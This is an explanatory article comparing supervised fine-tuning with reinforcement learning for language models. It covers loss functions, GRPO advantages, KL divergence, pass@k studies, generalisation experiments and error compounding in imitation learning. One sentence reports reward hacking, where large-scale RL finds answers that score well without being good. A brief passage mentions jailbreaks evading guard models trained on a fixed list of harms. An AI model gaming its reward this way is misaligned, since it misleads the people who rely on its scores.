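# The limits of supervised fine-tuning for reasoning and for adapting to new risks

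## What are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce example answers. A developer pairs prompts with answers worth imitating and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the main alternative, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. According to researchers, SFT without RL teaches weaker reasoning, adapts poorly to risks that appear after the example answers are written, and covers fewer of the situations that arise in complex tasks.

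### Training on examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both start from a pretrained model. In pretraining, a neural network processes a large amount of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. After SFT, it replies that the capital is Paris.

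SFT keeps the loss function of pretraining and changes the text. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The loss is

L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)], with the pair (x, y) drawn from a fixed dataset.

An answer is a string of tokens, so log π(y|x) is the sum of each token's log probability given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the example answer. A token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1. Developers often leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns only from the answers.

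In SFT, every token of every example has a target, so the model can learn a lot from little data. But the loss does not depend on whether the answer is right, so training makes wrong solutions in the dataset more probable just as it does correct ones. Any filtering for correctness has to happen before training. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states formally that SFT fits the frequency of the demonstrations and does not explicitly separate correct from incorrect ones.

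### Training on scored attempts

For RL the developer needs prompts and a way of scoring, and can do without example answers. The model produces a complete answer, called a rollout, and receives a reward r(x, y). Training tries to raise the average reward over rollouts that the model itself generates. The reward often comes from a program, with no slope for the optimiser to follow, so the usual technique, policy gradient, works on the probabilities of the rollouts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write its loss in a form that sits neatly beside the one for SFT:

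L_RL = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the model π.

The new factor A is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than other rollouts for the same prompt. Training makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Algorithms differ in how they calculate A. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train the reasoning model that it presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

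A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and four rollouts end in 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Because the only reward is for the final answer, all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so training pushes down the probability of a correct intermediate step in a failed attempt along with the probability of the wrong steps.

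If all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. This kind of RL therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. A rare success gets a large advantage: if only one of the sixteen rollouts that DeepSeek sampled per question were correct, its advantage would be +3.87. Lambert describes a disagreement over this effect. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the rollouts agree. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which would leave advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example above, but hard questions that the model has only just begun to solve then have less influence on training. The full GRPO objective also limits the size of each update and usually penalises drift from a reference model.

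### What separates the two methods

SFT and RL usually differ in who writes the training text. Text from the model being trained is on-policy, and text from people or another model is off-policy. RL as used here is on-policy, while SFT data usually comes from elsewhere, though the SFT loss doesn't require that. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) includes an intermediate case called Self-SFT, in which the starting model answers the prompts, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model is trained on the rest with ordinary SFT. Those answers are on-policy at the first update but become less so as the model changes. Generating a new batch at the start of each pass through the data keeps them closer to what the current model would write. Results from SFT on off-policy data therefore may not hold for SFT in general.

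Wrong answers are the second difference. SFT lowers the probability of a bad answer only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one and something else has gone up. A negative advantage lowers it directly. Here too the properties come apart, and Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that cover every combination:

| | Learns from right answers only | Learns from wrong answers too |
|---|---|---|
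| The model writes the text | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| The text comes from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives right answers a weight of one and wrong answers zero, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new ones sampled during training. SimPO trains on pairs of answers from outside sources, one good and one bad, and makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one.

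The methods also need different outside information: SFT needs someone to supply answers, while RL needs someone or something to judge the model's own. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the judging. DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to a math problem in a box, where a simple rule could check it, and ran the model's code against test cases. A score from this kind of check is called a verifiable reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses verifiable rewards to train the Mellum 2 model because every prompt in its RL data has an automatic check, which avoids the noise of a learned judge.

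Helpfulness and harm can rarely be checked this way, so developers train a reward model to imitate human or machine judgements. DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and another on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It did not use learned reward models in its reasoning training because large-scale RL tends to find answers that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. RL for safety therefore still depends on labels and the guidelines used to assign them.

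### KL divergence

Much of the theory comparing the two methods uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)].

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the demonstrations p solve a type of problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, while the model q uses algebra in 99% of cases and geometry in 1%. With natural logarithms, KL(p‖q) is 1.61 and KL(q‖p) is 0.64. As the model's use of geometry shrinks towards zero, KL(p‖q) grows without limit, while KL(q‖p) rises only to about 0.69. KL(p‖q), called forward KL, severely penalizes a model for missing anything in the demonstrations. KL(q‖p), called reverse KL, mostly penalizes it for producing what the demonstrations lack. A mode is a cluster of likely answers, so forward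 KL is described as "mode-covering" and reverse KL as "mode-seeking".

Minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the forward KL from the demonstrations to the model, since the two differ only by the entropy of the demonstrations, which training cannot change. RL corresponds to the reverse direction, with a different target. As Chen and colleagues set out, the standard objective rewards good answers and subtracts β · KL(π‖π₀), a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The ideal solution is

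π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

and training minimises KL(π‖π*). Take a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, with β = 0.5. Each right answer has its starting probability multiplied by about 7.4 before everything is rescaled to sum to one, so a model that was right 25% of the time would move to 71%. Among the right answers, the proportions stay exactly as they were in π₀. An SFT dataset carries proportions of its own, and they may have little to do with what the model did before.

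Shenfeld and colleagues also use the term "forward KL", but they mean KL(π₀‖π), the distance from the starting model to the fine-tuned one on prompts from the new task. This compares two models, rather than a model and the set of demonstrations. They use it to study forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training.

### Other terms

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. DeepSeek used its large reasoning model to train several smaller ones this way. If the student learns to copy the teacher's written answers, distillation is SFT, and *KDRL* (2025) derives its equivalence to minimizing the forward KL divergence from the teacher to the student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. DeepSeek used this form in *DeepSeek-V4*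 (2026) to merge more than ten specialist models into one.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. In one sample from DeepSeek's training, the model has to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides, squares again, reaches a fourth-degree equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and starts over from the original equation. Long chains of thought contain many such checks and changes of approach.

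In-distribution tests resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution tests differ from it in some stated way. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on mathematics problems. They use other mathematics problems as the in-distribution test, and science, action planning and multilingual tasks as the out-of-distribution tests. A harder equation and a chemistry question differ from the training problems in different ways, and a model can solve one and fail on the other.

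A guard model is a separate model that judges whether a request, an answer or an agent's action is unsafe. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the guard screens each prompt before it reaches the main model and each response before it reaches the user, and blocks what it judges unsafe. Developers usually train guards by SFT on examples labelled under a risk taxonomy, a fixed list of harm categories. Such a guard can miss harms that its training examples don't cover. In an example from *RSafe*, a guard trained on examples of violence and illegal tactics, but not copyright infringement, lets through the question "How can I download Netflix shows without paying?"

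### The three claims

Most developers of large models now use both SFT and RL. DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT, RL, SFT and RL again. It also trained a version called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the pretrained model. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained each of V4's specialist models with SFT and then GRPO, an RL algorithm, before merging them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports SFT followed by RL and two further stages of alignment training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that applied studies from 2023 to 2025 also moved towards combining the two. There are three proposed answers to what a model lacks if its developer stops after SFT, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

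The claim about reasoning is often put as "RL generalises, SFT memorises", the slogan in the title of Hou and colleagues' paper. On this view, two models trained on the same problems may do equally well on similar ones, but the SFT model does worse on unfamiliar ones. Hou and colleagues object that the usual comparison is unfair. Even with matched prompts, SFT may get one correct answer per prompt while RL generates eight rollouts. The claim would gain support if RL still did better on unfamiliar problems after SFT had received the same prompts, as many correct answers and as many rollouts in total. If more or better-chosen answers closed the gap without a change to the SFT loss, the data would explain the gap.

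The claim about new risks concerns safety training. Zheng and colleagues argue that guards trained by SFT often fail on new categories of harm and on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. *Beyond SFT* (2025) makes a similar argument about the safety training of reasoning models themselves, calling SFT alone insufficient. A fair test would train two models on the same labels, one by SFT and one by RL, and withhold one category of harm from both. A clear win for RL on that category would support the claim. A tie would count against it, as would an SFT model that caught up once its prompt contained the new rule. Any trained model also stays fixed until someone updates it, so a guard trained on last year's labels is a year out of date whether it was trained by SFT or RL. An SFT guard's failure on this year's risk is therefore evidence against SFT only if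 a different objective would have done better with the same data on the same date.

The claim about coverage matters most for agents, which take many actions in a row. One mistake can put an agent in a situation that no demonstrator ever reached. Jiang and colleagues trace this concern to older work on imitation, where small errors compound. During RL, the model experiences the consequences of its own mistakes and can learn from them. If the claim is right, agents trained by SFT will fail mainly in situations missing from their demonstrations, and agents trained on a similar number of their own attempts will recover more often. The claim would be much weaker if SFT did as well as RL when the demonstrations included mistakes and repairs, or if RL agents trained on an equally narrow set of tasks failed in the same situations.

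## Do models trained only on demonstrations reason worse on unfamiliar problems?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found that when the rules of a task changed between training and testing, SFT made a model much worse under the new rules and RL made it slightly better. The gap is smaller in mathematics, and SFT on long chains of thought closes a good part of it. What RL contributes is less clear, because a model without RL can often solve the same problems if it gets enough attempts.

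### New rules for an old task

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and images. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards. The prompt states the rule each time, so the model has all the information it needs.

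One hand in the paper is ace, 3, king, 6. If the king counts as 10, one solution is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24. If it counts as 13, that formula gives 33, so the model needs a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24.

The other task, V-IRL, is to navigate real streets. The model reads a list of directions and picks an action at each point along the route. It turns by compass direction ("north", "southeast") in training and by relative direction ("left", "slightly right") in the test. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

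The RL runs did not start from scratch. Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT and then continued from that point with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. When they skipped the initial SFT in the text card game, every RL run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling replies that contained no answer to score. The experiment therefore compares more SFT with RL after SFT. These are the results under the new rules:

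| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The GeneralPoints figures are the share of hands solved, while the V-IRL figures are the share of individual steps chosen correctly. Choosing one step correctly is much easier than finishing a route. At 45% per step, a model would finish a ten-step route about once in 3,000 tries. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

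Most of the difference between the RL and SFT models comes from the damage done by SFT. In text navigation they end up 90.5 points apart, and the SFT model's fall accounts for 79.5 of those points. The actions "forward" and "stop" are legal under both rules, so a model that had only kept its old compass words would still get some steps right. The SFT model's score of 1.3% suggests that the extra SFT harmed more than its choice of words for turning. RL's gains are modest, and the RL model still fails 85% of the card hands.

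Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules the same. After training on black cards, the RL model's score on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT model's fell to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised the score on routes in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. The card result is hard to interpret because SFT did poorly in the image version of the game even under the rule it had trained on. Chu and colleagues tried various learning rates, but no run kept improving beyond 30%.

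The two methods also learned from different material. Each SFT example was a single turn, with a prompt followed by the expert's correct formula or action, and contained no long chain of thought and no mistakes. During RL the model could try a card hand up to five times, and after each failure it received feedback from a checker on what had gone wrong. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, RL improved the score under the new card rule by 0.48 points with one attempt and by 5.99 points with ten.

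To test whether the data were to blame, the researchers ran SFT on card games that included errors and the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT memorises by nature. The experiment doesn't support so general a conclusion, because the new data still taught a single card rule and lacked long reasoning. Later studies that changed the data or the length of training got different results.

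### From mathematics to other subjects

Changing the value of a king is an artificial kind of novelty. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a more natural kind by testing whether models trained on mathematics improve at anything else. They tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, other reasoning tasks (science, code, planning and medical questions), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. RL models generally transferred more of their gains to other tasks, while SFT models often scored below their own base models on the non-reasoning tasks. But the models also differed in size, architecture and training data, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the training method.

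Huan and colleagues therefore trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems using either SFT or RL. For SFT, they generated solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept those with the correct final answer. They made one dataset with the larger model's "thinking" mode on, which produces long chains of thought, and one with it off. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. Each figure below is the average of four accuracy scores.

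| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, thinking on | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, thinking off | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(Some averages printed in the paper don't match its individual scores. For RL on other reasoning it has 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.)

SFT on mathematics demonstrations with long chains of thought came within 4 points of RL in mathematics, but outside mathematics it improved little except planning. RL on the same problems also improved other reasoning and coding. On the planning benchmark, ACPBench, the base model scored 10.7, the SFT model 68.6 and the RL model 65.4. That benchmark accounts for nearly all of SFT's 15-point average gain in reasoning outside mathematics. On the other three reasoning benchmarks, the average rose from 36.6 to 37.5 with SFT and to 46.2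 with RL. In coding, SFT lowered the score from 29.7 to 21.9, while RL raised it to 40.6.

The same benchmark distorts the index that Huan and colleagues use to measure transfer, which divides a model's relative gain in other subjects by its relative gain in mathematics. On other reasoning tasks, SFT with thinking off scores +741.5 and RL scores +79.6. The SFT model improved so little in mathematics that almost any gain elsewhere produces a very large index, so the raw scores are a better guide to transfer.

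The steep fall on non-reasoning tasks is a case of forgetting, which has its own literature. In this comparison, the SFT model learned from another model's writing and the RL model from its own, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss function from the effect of the text's source.

### Harder problems of the same kind

A problem can also be unfamiliar because it is harder than the ones in the training data. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, studied this with the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. They sorted the problems into four levels according to how well existing models did on them. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, varying the number of solutions, and let each model try every problem at least eight times. Their table of accuracy,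 in percent, also covers public models:

| | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT on 1,000 solutions | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| SFT on 10,000 solutions | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenThinker2 (SFT, about 1 million) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B (large-scale RL) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 3.1 |
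| STILL-3 (can run Python) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 72.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 |

A thousand demonstrations were enough for the medium problems, and their subject hardly mattered. A model fine-tuned only on calculus solutions scored 91.6% on these problems, which came from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT only memorises. The model seems to have learned to write long solutions that include checks, and to have applied this approach to topics the demonstrations did not cover. Training on short solutions, or on fewer than about 500 demonstrations, did not have this effect.

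The hard problems needed far more data. Each has several steps, and a model's chance of solving the whole problem is roughly the product of its chances on each step. Sun and colleagues split one geometry problem into four parts and gave them separately to s1.1, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions. It solved the parts 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. The product is 33%, close to the 37.5% it scored on the whole problem. QwQ-32B made mistakes only in the last part and solved the whole problem 75% of the time. More demonstrations made the steps more reliable, but the improvement slowed as the data grew, and accuracy levelled off at about 65%.

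Sun and colleagues note that models with RL or external tools passed this ceiling. The margin is thin for RL, since 64.6% and 70.8% correspond to 62 and 68 successes in 96 attempts. Nobody outside Alibaba, which made QwQ-32B, knows how much data went into it. Scores on the extremely hard problems are near zero partly because Sun and colleagues chose problems with accuracy below 10% for this group. QwQ-32B succeeded in one attempt out of 32, R1 in three and STILL-3 in eight, so running code helped more than RL did.

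The teacher's limits also matter here. One of these problems asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. Counting the cases by number of blue corners works well, but R1 kept trying a more complicated method, inclusion–exclusion over the possible rotations. A student trained on R1's solutions will tend to do the same. When Sun and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with R1 on the medium problems, about half the solutions followed an almost identical strategy and the rest a mostly similar one.

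Another result suggests that RL might be adding reliability. With 32 attempts per problem, the models fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions solved between 80% and 90% of the 30 problems at least once, nearly as many as R1, which reached 90% with eight attempts. On a single attempt, though, the fine-tuned models averaged between 51% and 59%, and R1 averaged almost 79%.

### Reliability and reach

Researchers separate these two qualities with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. Before RL, a model solves A in 10% of its attempts and B in 1%. After RL, it solves A in 90% and never solves B, so its pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. But in 256 attempts, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). Its pass@256 is therefore 96%,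 compared with 50% for the RL model.

In practice, researchers draw n answers per problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k contains a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four answers, one of them right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to RL models and their starting models in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. With one attempt the RL models won. With tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection:

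| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's accuracy nearly tripled, but the range of problems it could solve shrank. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems, so RL can also overfit to its training problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions. Because a model can reach a right answer by luck over many attempts, they read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found at least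 one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems.

By contrast, a model trained on R1's written solutions beat its base model at every value of k. In this comparison SFT extended the range of solvable problems and RL did not, which fits poorly with the slogan. However, the new solutions came from R1, which had itself gone through large-scale RL, so SFT passed on abilities that another process had to produce first.

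Later results for standard RL mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and finds that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run.

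The gain in reliability still matters, because a user who can't check 256 answers depends on the model's pass@1 accuracy. Pass@k comparisons of this kind also compare an RL model only with the model it was trained from, so they don't show how it compares with a model that had SFT on the same problems.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in an answer the gain from RL arises. On 120 AIME problems, they generated answers with Qwen3-4B-Base but used its RL version's token wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL model, but accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's own 19.3%. Simply starting each answer with "Alright", as the RL model does, raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the RL model's self-checking, cut accuracy to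 4.5%. The gain comes from choosing the right token at the right point in the answer, which simple rules don't reproduce.

The mixture also complicates Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Given 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the RL model each solved about 61% of the problems, and the mixture solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. RL seems to have taught the model to make useful decisions while reducing the variety of its answers, so a low pass@256 may understate what the model learned.

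### Can longer RL find new solutions?

Yue and colleagues stopped at 450 steps in the experiment above and left open whether much more RL would change the outcome. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does. It combines longer training with a broad mix of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model, and reports success on problems that the base model failed even with many attempts. But nobody can search everything that went into an ordinary language model's pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new or already appeared, if rarely, in that data.

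Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial puzzle. The model learns rules for rewriting strings of letters. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contains only single steps like these. In RL, the model has to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depends on the format and the final letter. Most of the test problems would exceed that limit if solved one step at a time, so the model needs shortcuts such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

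Before RL, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. Failing all 32,768 attempts at those 32 problems implies an average success rate below about 1 in 11,000. After RL, the model could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps around iteration 12,500. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers, with the same prompts. Repeated SFT improved faster than RL at first, then levelled off while RL continued to improve.

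They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After SFT taught it to remove one gate at a time, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits short enough for this method, but almost none of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four groups of 40, ordered by increasing difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also used a shortcut that neither stage of training had demonstrated or required, and applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

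This is good evidence that RL can do more than make existing solutions more likely. But these problems are hard because of the token limit, and with a higher limit the starting model might have solved them using small steps it already knew. RL built new procedures out of familiar parts, and the shortcuts never properly developed when the pretraining data contained few runs of consecutive shortening steps.

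Other experiments give mixed results on how far models can build new skills from old ones through RL. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, conclude that models learn new skills in RL by combining old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the model combines several numbers to reach a target. They found that what models learned through RL carried over to larger sets of numbers and to formulas with unseen structures. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after RL but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required an entirely different strategy.

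In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that RL produced no new strategies and that the demonstrations determined how much it could achieve. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or by a random mixture of the two. After SFT, all three versions scored about 80%. They then trained each version with RL on longer puzzles. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, but the model that had seen both methods passed 95% because it learned which one suited each type of puzzle.

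Training length may explain part of the disagreement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL for 500 to 1,000 steps, and in the letter puzzle the shortcuts had hardly appeared after several thousand steps. Steps in such different set-ups aren't equivalent, so this is only a plausible guess. Problem difficulty probably matters too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that RL mainly sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. This is consistent with GRPO, in which a model learns nothing from a prompt if every rollout fails. With eight rollouts per prompt, a model that solves a problem one time in ten gets at least one success in 57% of groups, compared with 0.8% for a model that solves it one time in a thousand.

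## Why might imitation teach weaker reasoning than trial and error?

Theorists have proposed three main reasons why SFT might teach weaker reasoning than RL. A model trained by imitation may reach situations its demonstrations don't cover, and do worse there. It may also never learn to back out of dead ends, because flawless demonstrations don't include any. Finally, judging answers may be easier to learn than writing them, which would let RL get more out of the same data. These arguments all use simplified mathematical models, and they lead to different predictions about what would close the gap.

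### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The oldest argument comes from research on robots and self-driving cars, where engineers use behaviour cloning, which means training a system to copy an expert's recorded actions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, in which the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token.

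Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that supervised learning assumes test cases come from the same source as training cases, but an imitator's actions affect which cases it encounters next. If a driving model trained to imitate a careful human drifts slightly to the right, it encounters a view of the road that the human never recorded. It steers worse there and drifts further. Similarly, a language model in SFT learns to predict each token from text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

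Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple derivation of the cost. Suppose a task has H steps worth one point each, and the imitator departs from the expert with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it is lost after its first mistake and earns nothing more. That mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs H − t + 1 points, so the expected loss is

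Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1), summed over t from 1 to H.

This is never more than εH². An imitator that recovers immediately loses one point per mistake, or εH in total.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the imitator that can't recover loses 4.9 points by the exact sum, below the εH² bound of 10. The imitator that recovers loses 0.1 points. If the task grows to 1,000 steps, the first loss rises about 75-fold to 368 points, and the second rises tenfold to 1 point.

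In many reasoning problems, only the final answer counts. If every mistake is fatal, a model with an error rate of ε per step succeeds over H steps with probability (1 − ε)^H. At ε = 0.1%, that is 90.5% for 100 steps and 36.8% for 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues note that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that this is a fundamental limitation of models that write one token after another. But the same formula applies to a model trained by RL, which also writes one token after another. RL can improve the result only by making mistakes rarer or by teaching the model to repair them, and it has an opportunity to do both because it trains on the model's own text. The share of tokens that differ from the expert's also overstates ε, because many differences are harmless, such as a synonym.

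In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that the argument about recovery applies to language models. A driver can steer back to the middle of the lane, but a language model can only add tokens, not delete them. A reasoning model can partly make up for this by writing that its last step was wrong and starting again, as DeepSeek's model did with its equation. But SFT teaches a model to do this only if the demonstrations include such corrections.

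### When errors need not compound

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether the factor of H² is a flaw of behaviour cloning or of imitation in general. In tasks with a finite number of situations, S, a learner given N recordings of an expert loses at most about SH²/N points with behaviour cloning, ignoring constants and, if the expert sometimes varies its actions, a logarithmic factor. They proved that no other method can do better in the worst case.

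This remains true even with the popular remedy from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), in which the learner acts for itself and the expert shows it what to do in the situations it reaches. The worst case contains situations that the learner never reaches in its N practice runs. When it later reaches one, it has no data on what the expert would do there or where each action leads.

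Information about where actions lead does help. With 100 situations, 100 steps and a million recordings, and ignoring constants, behaviour cloning loses 1 point. A method that uses the known consequences of each action loses 0.1, and no method can guarantee a loss below 0.01. Those consequences are easy to know when writing an answer, because choosing a token only adds it to the text. But almost every unfinished answer counts as a separate situation, so the number of situations, S, is too large for the formula to give a useful guarantee for a language model.

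Rajaraman and colleagues also revisited the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that errors can grow with H². A cloned policy solves it perfectly after a single demonstration. The example describes a learner that errs at a given rate, and behaviour cloning wouldn't produce that learner.

In 2024 Foster and colleagues showed that the dependence on H can disappear altogether. Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result for language models. Let n be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. If one of the candidates matches the expert exactly, the model that minimises the SFT loss satisfies

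D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where D, the Hellinger distance, measures how far the model's distribution over whole answers lies from the expert's. If each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below the expert's. The length of the answer appears nowhere in the formula.

With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, D² is at most 0.0034 and D is at most 0.058. The model therefore scores at most 5.8 points in 100 below the expert, whether its answers have 100 tokens or 10,000. (A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, but a similar result covers that case.)

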